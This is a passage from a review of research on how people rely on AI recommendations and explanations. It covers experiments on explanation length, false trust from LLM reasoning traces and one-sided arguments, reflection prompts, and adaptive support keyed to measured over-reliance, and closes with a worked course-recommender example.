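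Ehsan and colleagues call both groups' faith in numbers unwarranted. The numbers show which move the program rates highest but not why. That criticism is fair, although the ranking task exaggerates the problem. The three robots moved identically, so they were equally intelligent, but participants couldn't rank them equally. Ranking the robot that gave numbers above the one that announced its moves was therefore no more mistaken than the reverse. Participants' comments are better evidence of misplaced faith than their rankings. The AI students' wish to use the numbers for repairs was reasonable, since a real developer would normally have labels for them. A few of these students worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number.

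The students had also recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots. Their liking for numbers may have come more from that course than from general knowledge of AI. Someone who knows a lot about why chatbots invent references might not be especially interested in such numbers.

Both groups preferred the explanation that gave reasons, though it was the least connected to the robot's calculation. The reasons came from a separate language system that produced what a person might plausibly have said while making the same moves, whereas the numbers came from the program that chose the moves. So knowledge of AI did not lead the students to prefer the more faithful explanation. Nobody had to decide whether to send a robot or follow its advice, so the study can't show whether any of the explanations improved decisions.

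AI knowledge might still help people interpret information that has a clear meaning. In a field study that Ehsan and colleagues cite, business analysts read an AI's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists thought about which kinds of error it made. A doctor who receives a cancer warning from an AI would want to know which kinds of error it makes, because a system that raises many false alarms calls for a different response from one that misses tumours.

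### How much detail people like

Detail in an explanation can mean several things. In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) use an earlier distinction between soundness, which is how truthfully an explanation describes the system, and completeness, which is how much of the system it describes. A long explanation could lack both. They gave 31 people, all with at least one scientific publication, a choice of three levels of explanation for recommended tweets. They concluded that people's opinions of each level depended on the type of user and the explanation's purpose, though 31 people is very few for comparing several types of user.

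In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that ordinary consumers like detailed explanations. They had expected the opposite, because earlier researchers had argued that people with little AI expertise want simple explanations. In their first experiment, 249 people visited a fictional website that recommended a health plan. Some saw a 55-word explanation that listed the factors behind the recommendation, and others saw a 120-word version that also described the calculation. The longer version made people feel more assured about the system and feel that they understood it better, though the effect on understanding was only just statistically significant.

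The second experiment involved 235 people and a car insurance task, with a bigger difference in explanation length (53 versus 398 words). The explanation either appeared automatically or stayed hidden until the person pressed a button. The table shows how well people felt they understood the system, on a five-point scale.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
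| Available on request | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The longer explanation helped only when people didn't have to press a button to see it. Nizette and colleagues suggest that managing the display adds to people's mental load. A simpler possibility is that some people never pressed the button, so the length of the hidden text could not have affected them.

These ratings measure a feeling of understanding, which can be wrong. Both websites only pretended to analyse people's data, so the longer explanations made people feel they better understood a calculation that never took place. Greater assurance was also associated with more trust, and people who thought the system competent and honest were more willing to accept its recommendation. The experiments did not distinguish good health plans from bad ones, so the extra acceptance could have been appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

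The participants rated their own AI literacy, averaging 3.45 out of 5 in the first experiment and 3.21 in the second. The researchers used these ratings only to describe the samples, so the results can't show whether AI knowledge changes how much detail people want.

### Explanations for films and music

For films, the content of an explanation seems to matter more than its presence. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025), Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha randomly assigned 759 people in the United States to three groups, all of which received film recommendations from GPT-4 Turbo. One group got no explanation, one got a generic account of the film's appeal, and one got an explanation that connected the film to others the person had seen. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

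| | No explanation | Generic | Connected to viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and ability to give feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Generic explanations did not improve trust or transparency, and they made people less willing to watch the film than no explanation did. This may have been useful, since one man said in a follow-up interview that the explanations had helped him see the films weren't for him. If such people would have disliked the films, the generic explanations reduced over-reliance. But nobody watched a film as part of the experiment, so we can't tell whether they would have.

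The experiment is weak evidence about the effect of detail, because Feng and colleagues kept the explanations to a similar length of at most 100 words. Their warning about too much detail comes from the comments of participants, who disagreed with one another. A 37-year-old man found too much detail could be overwhelming, while an 87-year-old woman said more detail helped her decide.

Feng and colleagues measured how often people watched films and used recommenders, and how useful they found recommenders, but not their knowledge of AI. Frequency of recommender use, the closest of these measures to experience, had no clear relationship with any of the ratings. In their main statistical model, people who watched more films, or thought recommenders more useful, gave higher ratings overall, but they might have done so without any explanation. The model doesn't test Feng and colleagues' claim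 that more engaged users benefited most from explanations connected to their viewing history.

In *To Explain or not to Explain* by Millecamp, Htun and colleagues (2019), 71 Spotify users made one playlist with a plain music recommender and another with a version that explained its suggestions. The explanations were charts that compared each song's tempo, energy and other qualities with the user's settings. They raised confidence among people with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but seemed to lower it among people with a high need for cognition.

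This result suggests that thoughtful users don't always welcome more information. People who studied the charts may have noticed when a song fitted their settings badly, in which case their lower confidence would be an improvement in trust calibration. But need for cognition isn't AI knowledge, and someone can enjoy thinking hard without knowing anything about recommenders. Millecamp and colleagues also asked about confidence in trying new technology, but 63 of the 71 participants placed themselves in the top category and none in the bottom one, which left almost no one to compare them with.

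*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) has similar limits. In the study, 170 people rated a recommender, and more interactive explanations raised their trust. The personal traits it measured were decision-making style, social awareness and familiarity with charts, so it adds to the evidence that people differ without showing whether AI knowledge matters.

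### Longer answers, more confidence

Well before chatbots were common, researchers suspected that longer explanations persuade people more. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations* (2020) describes a study in which long and highly confident explanations were more persuasive. It also reports that explanations mostly made people less efficient because they had more to read.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra length helps people judge an answer. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with an AI's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. For 179 of these people, the researchers varied the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words,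 gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at recognising the right ones. On Fernandes and colleagues' measure for the logic problems, where guessing gives 50%, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons. The data provided moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

Both figures are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers varied how sure the AI sounded regardless of whether it was right, which would have pushed people's judgements towards chance. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations did slightly better, at 59% to 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong much better, 75% to 78% of the time, but the explanations didn't reflect this.

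Telling people the model's confidence helped them judge its answers, at least in a simulation. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" came with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In those cases, people estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This wording helped more than a hundred-word explanation did. No participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, though, so people might respond differently once they learned that they could depend on it.

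The multiple-choice questions also show that doubting an AI's answer is not enough to improve on it. After seeing the AI's answer, participants chose their own and agreed with the AI 82% of the time. The answers they rejected were right only 39% of the time, compared with about half of all the AI's answers, so participants had some sense of which to doubt. But their replacements were right only 33% of the time. Like the Estonian students who rejected ChatGPT's solutions to maths puzzles, they lacked the subject knowledge to choose better answers.

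The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones, so people may no longer overestimate chatbots' accuracy on questions like these. There is less reason to expect a newer model's longer answers to be easier to judge.

### Arguments for and against

Most explanations support the answer they accompany. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared these with explanations that argue both sides. They gave high-school graduates eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

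Each participant saw one of five formats, with 25 people per format:

- the solution alone
- the reasoning trace, which is the working that the model writes before its final answer
- a summary of the trace, similar to what most leading chatbots show
- an argument that the answer is right, written after the answer
- arguments for and against the answer, also written afterwards

Palod and colleagues also measured false trust:

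False-trust rate = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right

Guessing would give a false-trust rate of about 50%, because half the answers were wrong. Selectivity, the difference between the first two columns below, is calculated from the published figures.

| Format | Right answers judged right | Wrong answers judged right | Selectivity | Accuracy of judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
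| Solution alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations persuaded people regardless of whether the answer was right. With reasoning traces, people accepted many more right answers than with the solution alone, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. With summaries, they accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers. Every kind of explanation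 had a lower false-trust rate than the solution alone, although the paper reports that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they were shown arguments for and against. But the whole pattern could be due to chance. Each format had only about 200 judgements, so the margin of error for a difference in accuracy between two formats is roughly 10 percentage points, and the largest difference was under 7. The true margin is somewhat wider because each person made eight of the judgements.

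The ranking of the formats also depends on how often the AI is right. The researchers deliberately made it wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 71% of answers correctly with the one-sided argument and 66% with arguments for and against. The one-sided argument would do better because there would be many more right answers to accept. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly. Arguments against an answer are most useful when the AI is often wrong or when its mistakes have very serious consequences.

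### Knowing the problem

The experiment also shows how subject knowledge changes what explanations do. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy of their judgements and the second is false trust.

| Format | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Couldn't solve it |
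|---|---|---|---|
| Solution alone | 80.0% / 29.2% | 47.4% / 51.0% | 46.7% / 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% / 33.3% | 61.7% / 41.3% | 58.9% / 43.9% |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% / 21.4% | 51.8% / 44.9% | 57.0% / 48.1% |
| Argument for | 76.9% / 33.3% | 61.0% / 37.3% | 51.2% / 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% / 28.6% | 64.0% / 35.7% | 56.7% / 45.9% |

People who knew the solution did best with no explanation. They had written down their own answer first, so they could check whether the AI's matched. Their accuracy was lower with traces and with two-sided arguments, perhaps because these gave them reasons to doubt their own correct answers. But judging from the percentages, the 61.5% figure appears to come from only 13 judgements, 8 of them correct, so it is weak evidence.

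Explanations seem to have helped more when people had partial knowledge. Among those who might have solved the problem with time, accuracy was 17 points higher with arguments for and against than with the solution alone. Perhaps these people could recognise a good objection that they couldn't have thought of themselves. The idea is plausible and worth testing again, but it is based on the largest of four differences in that column, and this format looked less promising in the other columns.

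People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better on both measures with the reasoning trace than with two-sided arguments. No format came close to making up for missing subject knowledge, as their best result, 58.9%, was far below the 80% reached by people who knew the solution and saw no explanation.

Palod and colleagues asked how often participants used AI tools, but these results compare participants only by familiarity with the problems, not by knowledge of AI. A person who used chatbots every day could easily have been in the last column for all eight problems.

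### Helpful and useful

People's opinions of the five formats were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. Participants said that one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 72% for arguments for and against, 64% for summaries and 57% for reasoning traces. Yet people accepted wrong answers most often with one-sided arguments, and their accuracy with reasoning traces was the joint highest.

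A company that asked its users which explanation helped them most would therefore have chosen the one-sided argument. That argument was popular even though another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered, so it could not have been an account of how R1 reached the answer. Similarly, participants in the robot study preferred plausible reasons to the values the program had actually used.

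When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they judged 87% of the answers right, and their judgments were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 36% right, and their judgments were correct 67% of the time. These results don't mean that traces should be unhelpful, because people may have called a trace helpful after already deciding to believe the answer. A muddled trace may also have been a weak sign that the answer was wrong, since the published figures imply that about 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones.

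Knowledge of AI could matter here because reasoning traces are easy to misunderstand. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that a faulty trace can accompany a correct answer. Someone who knows this might be more suspicious of a neat trace, but they would still have to find the mistake in the physics.

Other features of an answer may help people more than its explanation does. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources give readers something to check besides the explanation, and inconsistencies show them where to start checking.

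### Do people who know more want more detail?

The table shows which characteristic each of the main studies used to compare people, and what the study measured.

| Study | How people differed | Liking or felt understanding | Trust or confidence | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | AI knowledge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nizette and colleagues | Not compared | Yes | Yes | No |
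| Feng and colleagues | Film watching, use and opinion of recommenders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Millecamp and colleagues | Need for cognition, musical knowledge and other traits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Not compared | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palod and colleagues | Knowledge of each problem | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence that people with more AI knowledge want more detail is weak. Only the robot study compared people by AI knowledge, and it varied the kind of explanation more than the amount. The AI students liked the numbers more than the other group did, but both groups liked plain reasons best. Consumers who rated their own AI literacy as middling preferred the longer explanations of health plans and insurance. Most people may want more detail when a decision is expensive or concerns their health, regardless of how much they know about AI.

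People with different knowledge seem to want explanations for different purposes. The AI students wanted to find faults, while the other group wanted confirmation that the robot was doing what it said. A developer who has to repair a recommender has good reason to want its internal numbers, even if they don't help anyone decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. The belief that experts need more detail may come largely from confusing the task of repairing a system with that of deciding whether to accept its recommendations.

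There is even less evidence that giving knowledgeable people more detail improves their decisions. None of these studies tested this, and there are reasons to expect little benefit. The AI students read more into the numbers than was justified, and in the study of logic problems, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI did no better with ChatGPT. Detail about how a system works helps people spot a wrong recommendation only if the mistake is visible in that detail. For example, a film recommender's similarity scores may reveal that it has confused two actors with the same name, but a list of the factors behind an insurance quote won't reveal that one of them has the wrong value unless the list includes the values.

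A proper test would have to be much larger than the study by Palod and colleagues. Researchers could randomly assign short or detailed explanations to people with high and low AI knowledge. They would need about 600 people, each judging 20 recommendations, half of them wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups in how much the detailed explanations improved selectivity. They would also have to measure subject knowledge, or they could mistake its effect for that of AI knowledge.

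## Designing recommenders for users with different experience

Besides explaining its advice, a recommender can make people think before they accept it, withhold it until they ask for it, or reward them for being right. Each option requires time, money or patience and may help some users but hinder others, so designers must choose which to use and whether to give everyone the same ones.

### Reflection before acceptance

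Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested a short pause for thought with 342 students at a Chinese university. The students answered 24 questions about logic, data and the credibility of claims. A third worked alone. The rest gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and then gave a final answer. Half of the ChatGPT users also had to answer three questions before finalising: what their own reason for the answer was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation had evidence behind it, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

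| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final accuracy | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence (0–100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Time per question | – | 86 seconds | 105 seconds |

Ren concludes that reflection did not make students reject AI advice in general, but does not report how much correct advice they rejected. We can estimate the minimum they accepted from their accuracy, because ChatGPT was right about two thirds of the time and anyone who rejected a correct answer got the question wrong. Students without the reflection questions scored 72.4%, so they must have accepted at least 90% of the correct advice. Students with the questions must have accepted at least 82%. Selectivity, the gap between the shares of correct and wrong advice accepted, was therefore at least 43 percentage points with reflection and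 at most 38 without it.

Ren's figures are inconsistent. The article reports that students without the reflection questions scored 72.4%, but also that they agreed with ChatGPT on only 59% of questions, which would limit their score to about 51%. Reflection improves selectivity whichever figure is right, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Reflection took about 18 seconds per question, or roughly four minutes for each wrong answer it kept users from accepting. That is little time to spend when the AI is wrong on a third of the questions, but it would rise to more than an hour if the AI were wrong on one in 50.

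Ren also found that experience and AI literacy were related to accepting wrong advice in opposite ways. Students who had used generative AI one standard deviation more than average had about 20% higher odds of accepting it, while those who rated their AI literacy one standard deviation higher had about 19% lower odds. Reflection worked about equally well when Ren excluded the heaviest users, but Ren didn't test whether heavy users and newcomers benefited differently.

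### Questions about the AI's plan

Reflection is harder to design for long pieces of writing, where a user has to judge a whole draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written drafts for five tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed, and three of the five plans contained a deliberate error. Before their final judgement, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, a second considered what would happen if its most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

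People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who imagined a failed step missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. There was no sign that the questions made people reject good drafts, since the control group rejected them most often.

In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. But the order of all four groups is the reverse of that in the first analysis, and drafts with errors appear easier to judge than those without. The simplest explanation is that the second analysis counted correct judgements as incorrect. If so, people did judge drafts better with the questions about assumptions than with no questions. Until someone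 checks this, the experiment is weak evidence for using the questions.

In separate interviews with 12 people, one called the assumption questions "more annoying than helpful", and another said the questions about a failed step interrupted their thinking. Participants in the main experiment rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, but the group that received both didn't judge drafts significantly better than any other group. People who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their minds about a draft during the review. They may have judged it well the first time, or they may have been less willing to give up a wrong opinion.

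### Advice on request or on disagreement

A recommender could also let people think first and ask for advice only if they want it. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 80 people to decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. When people could choose whether to see its advice, they asked for it on 26.5% of pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it.

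This happened because people who didn't ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed good advice, and the two effects cancelled out. When people did ask, they were usually unsure, so they tended to follow whatever the AI proposed. Advice on request therefore depends on people knowing when they need help, and someone who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask.

In another experiment with 86 people, Kokje and colleagues showed the advice only when it contradicted the person's first answer. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all decisions.

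| | Advice always shown | Advice shown on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, and people saw advice on only about 15% of pairs, but the difference in total errors was not statistically significant. Participants knew the rule, so they could infer from seeing no advice that the AI agreed with them, even when both were wrong. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people ended up wrong 38% of the time, compared with 28% when they always saw the advice. This design suits people who make different mistakes from the AI, but it is riskier for people whose judgement has come to resemble the AI's, as first estimates did over 30 rounds in the credit-rating experiments.

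### Rewards for accuracy

People might check more carefully if mistakes had consequences for them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

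In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the results of one of these experiments, which had 843 participants and included a reminder of the payment before every question.

| | No AI, no reward | No AI, reward | AI, no reward | AI, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
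| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

The reward led people to ask for AI advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to answer more accurately when AI was available. But it restored only a little of their willingness to say "I don't know". At these rates, people with both AI and the reward would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people with the reward and no AI.

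The experiments can't show whether rewards improve judgement. The advice was almost always wrong, so participants had very little good advice to reject, and under-reliance could not appear. A reward that made people suspicious of all advice would have produced the same results as one that made them more discerning. To distinguish these effects, the researchers would have to repeat the experiments with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

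Rewarding users for correct choices also requires someone to know the right answer. An employer could do this in training exercises, but a shopping assistant can't reward users for choosing the right laptop.

### The case for adapting to the user

Most of these designs mainly address one kind of error, but people differ in which kind they make, and the same person may change from one hour to the next. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked doctors to diagnose a series of patients with a simulated AI's help and to rate their trust in it after each case. In cases where the doctors had first given a different answer from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. In the same kind of case, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. An interruption that makes everyone more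 doubtful of the AI would therefore help when trust is high and do harm when it is low.

New and experienced users may need different kinds of help from a recommender. A newcomer may need to be told that it doesn't know about last week's price changes. Someone who uses it every day probably knows this already but may have stopped checking prices and need a reason to start again. Ren's finding that heavier users accepted more wrong advice fits this idea, although the difference was small.

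### Why a profile can mislead

A recommender needs information about users to adapt to them, but asking them is unreliable, as shown by the self-rated AI literacy of the people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people who overestimate themselves may also follow an accurate AI too little, so a recommender that relied on their self-ratings would give them less support when they needed more. Self-ratings are still of some use, since Ren's literacy questionnaire slightly predicted who accepted wrong advice.

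Personality questionnaires also do little to predict who will over-rely on AI. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that a person's over-reliance stayed stable throughout a session but was only marginally related to personality.

Another option is to watch what people do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified five behaviour patterns related to over-reliance. People who relied too much kept returning to the AI's answer and might paste in all of it, while more careful users read the task first and worked more independently after checking. But Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of estimating trust from people's interactions with the AI, and none reliably identified when trust was high or low.

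Even an accurate profile can go out of date, because doubts that were justified about last year's model may be unwarranted now. A profile may hold for only some topics, since someone who is careful about medicines may take less care with travel. People may also resent a system that decides how much help they get. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), participants disagreed about how and when an adaptive assistant should step in, and how much control they wanted over it. A daily user who has to answer three questions before each recommendation may switch to another product.

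### Direct tests of adaptation

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance directly instead of asking participants about it. Participants had 20 minutes to choose medicines for fictional aliens by solving logic puzzles. Early in the session, the researchers inserted probe questions with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. Responses to two easy probes predicted with 92% accuracy whether a person was in the more over-reliant half of the group. Adding response times and personality scores didn't improve the prediction.

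The 92% is probably too high, because the researchers appear to have judged the prediction against over-reliance in the first half of the session, which included the probes themselves. They also tried four kinds of probe on 147 people in total, so the figure for the best kind may come from fewer than 40 people.

In a second experiment, the system adapted its help after two probes. For people it classed as over-reliant, it showed recommendations when the AI's confidence was high and hid them when it was low. These people became more accurate than similar people who got other kinds of help. Adapting the help made no difference for everyone else.

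This result depends on the policy's design, which counted the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. Hiding uncertain recommendations therefore meant hiding the wrong ones, which would help anyone inclined to accept them. Real models are often confident when they are wrong, so the benefit would probably be smaller with them.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that adapted to the trust people reported after each decision. It gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% in the best of several results. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, but pauses didn't help with under-reliance. The groups were small, with 30 members of the public or 20 doctors in each. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, which kept their trust closer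 to the AI's performance than it might be in ordinary use.

A larger study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, described by Harvard SEAS, included two experiments in which 316 and 964 people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. The system showed a full recommendation, a partial explanation or no answer, depending on the person's skill in an initial test, how much they enjoyed thinking, and the AI's confidence. When the system was optimised for accuracy, people made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. But because it also adapted to the AI's confidence on each question, hiding low-confidence answers from everyone might have achieved some of the same gain.

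In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support works for each person as they use it. They used simulations to identify the kinds of expertise for which a personalized policy should outperform a single policy for everyone, and in experiments with people they found personalized policies useful in some settings. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this approach assumes people will keep responding to each form of support in the same way. An exploratory finding by Swaroop and colleagues supports this objection: the help people saw early in a session affected how they used later help.

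| Study | What the system adapted to, or could adapt to | Tested adaptation? |
|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues | Acceptance of planted errors | Yes |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Trust reported after each decision | Yes |
| Harvard SEAS | Tested skill, enjoyment of thinking, AI confidence | Yes |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Results with each form of support | Yes |
| *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* | Patterns of copying and checking | No, only suggested it |
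| *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* | Over-reliance during the session | No, only suggested it |

None of these four tests adapted the system to how long or how often people had used AI. Their results support adapting it to what a person does with advice, which experience predicts only weakly.

### A course recommender

A university could apply these ideas to a system that recommends courses. No one can know in advance whether a student will enjoy a course, but the university can check some recommendations against its own rules. For example, if the system recommends a machine-learning course to a fictional student who hasn't taken the required linear algebra, the recommendation is wrong.

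Suppose each new user sees 12 practice recommendations of this kind, six right and six wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. The recommender then estimates two rates:

Estimated over-reliance rate = (wrong recommendations accepted + 1) ÷ (wrong recommendations shown + 2)

Estimated under-reliance rate = (right recommendations rejected + 1) ÷ (right recommendations shown + 2)

The added numbers keep the estimate from depending too heavily on a few items. Without them, someone who rejected all six wrong recommendations would have an estimated over-reliance rate of zero.

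Next, the recommender has to decide which students should complete a two-minute check of the course's requirements before enrolling. Suppose 10 of every 100 real recommendations are wrong. A student who takes a wrong course wastes 30 hours, while one who misses a right course loses 5 hours because their next choice is less useful. The check prevents a third of wrong acceptances, but it also leads students to reject 5% of the right courses. Over 100 recommendations, the check takes 3.3 hours and the student loses another 22.5 hours from missed courses, for a total of about 26 hours. The check saves 100 hours multiplied by the student's over-reliance rate.

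| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Two years | One week |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 6) | 5 | 1 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 6) | 0 | 3 |
| Estimated over-reliance rate | 75% | 25% |
| Estimated under-reliance rate | 12.5% | 50% |
| Hours the check would save per 100 recommendations | 49 | −1 |

Ana should get the check, along with the main reason against each course. Ben rejects too many good courses, and the check wouldn't help him on average, so he should see which requirements each course meets. A student who scored badly on both measures would need something else, such as the degree rules next to each recommendation or a meeting with an adviser. That student may not know the rules, and changing how much they trust the recommender wouldn't help.

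If the check didn't put anyone off good courses, the university could give it to everyone instead of adapting it. By the same calculation, the check would then be worthwhile for any student who accepted more than about 3% of wrong recommendations. Adapting is useful mainly when a safeguard against accepting wrong recommendations makes people reject good ones, or the reverse.

Six items give only a rough estimate. Ana's over-reliance rate could plausibly be from 48% to 95%, and Ben's from 5% to 52%. The recommender should therefore treat students only slightly differently at first, repeat a few items each term and whenever the underlying model changes, and let students change the settings themselves.

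Students may also be more careful in a test than when choosing real courses. Hidden errors would give a more realistic result. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises in which organisations test whether staff can recognise mistakes in AI advice. In a course recommender, though, a student might plan a term around a planted error. The system would have to reveal the error immediately, and students might then trust the real recommendations less.

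### Why not use account age?

A recommender can use account age without making anyone take a test. But it would probably give Ben, the newcomer, more checks than he needs and Ana too few. Their case is invented, so it can't show that this is typical, and in some products long-time users may be more careful. The usefulness of account age depends on how much it reveals about a particular person.

Ren's data allow a rough comparison. Among students without the reflection questions, the share of wrong advice accepted had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. Each student saw only about eight wrong recommendations, so some of that spread was chance. After allowing for chance, the real differences between students have a variance of about 0.033, and each test item adds chance variation of about 0.20. A test with six wrong recommendations would then capture about half of the real differences:

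0.033 ÷ (0.033 + 0.20 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.5

Earlier AI use captures about 5% of them, or about a fifth at the top of its margin of error. Account age would probably do worse, because it doesn't measure how much someone uses AI or include their use of other products. These figures are approximate, especially given the inconsistencies in Ren's article, but the gap is large. Account age could still help a recommender decide when to show an introduction or repeat the test.

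### Acceptance rates and later outcomes

To judge whether the recommender works, the university can most easily measure the share of recommendations that students accept, but no particular share is the right one. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that researchers have used to identify excessive acceptance: people accept more recommendations than the AI gets right, accept wrong recommendations more often than right ones, or abandon right answers more often than wrong ones after seeing the AI's recommendation. Checking for any of these requires knowing which recommendations were right, which a company usually doesn't know. The acceptance rate also includes people who would have made the same choice anyway, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred from such cases.

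*Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026) proposes interpreting the acceptance rate alongside what happens afterwards. In her example, users of a conversational AI search tool on Redfin, a US property site, were 47% more likely to request home tours than people who used ordinary filters. Nkoom points out that people who choose the AI tool may already be keener buyers. Even if the tool did cause the extra tours, buyers gain little from visiting houses that don't suit them. She suggests comparing acceptance with buyers' ratings after the tour, and treats high acceptance followed by poor matches as a sign of over-reliance.

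That pattern is a good reason to investigate, but it could also mean that the recommendations were poor in ways nobody could have spotted. For example, a home buyer can't tell from a listing that the neighbours play the drums. Adding deliberate errors or items with known answers can help show whether the user was careless or the recommender was bad.

The course recommender shows how acceptance can mislead. Suppose the university compares two versions, each making 1,000 recommendations to similar students.

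| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 600 | 450 |
| Accepted courses later dropped | 120 | 20 |
| Accepted courses completed | 480 | 430 |

Version A has higher acceptance and more completed courses. But under the earlier assumptions, its 50 extra completed courses are worth 250 hours, while its 100 extra dropped courses waste 3,000 hours. A team with a target for acceptance would still choose version A.

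Reported trust would be no safer as a target. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review of earlier studies, found that falls in reported trust did not consistently change how much people relied on AI. It recommends designing for calibration instead of maximum trust.

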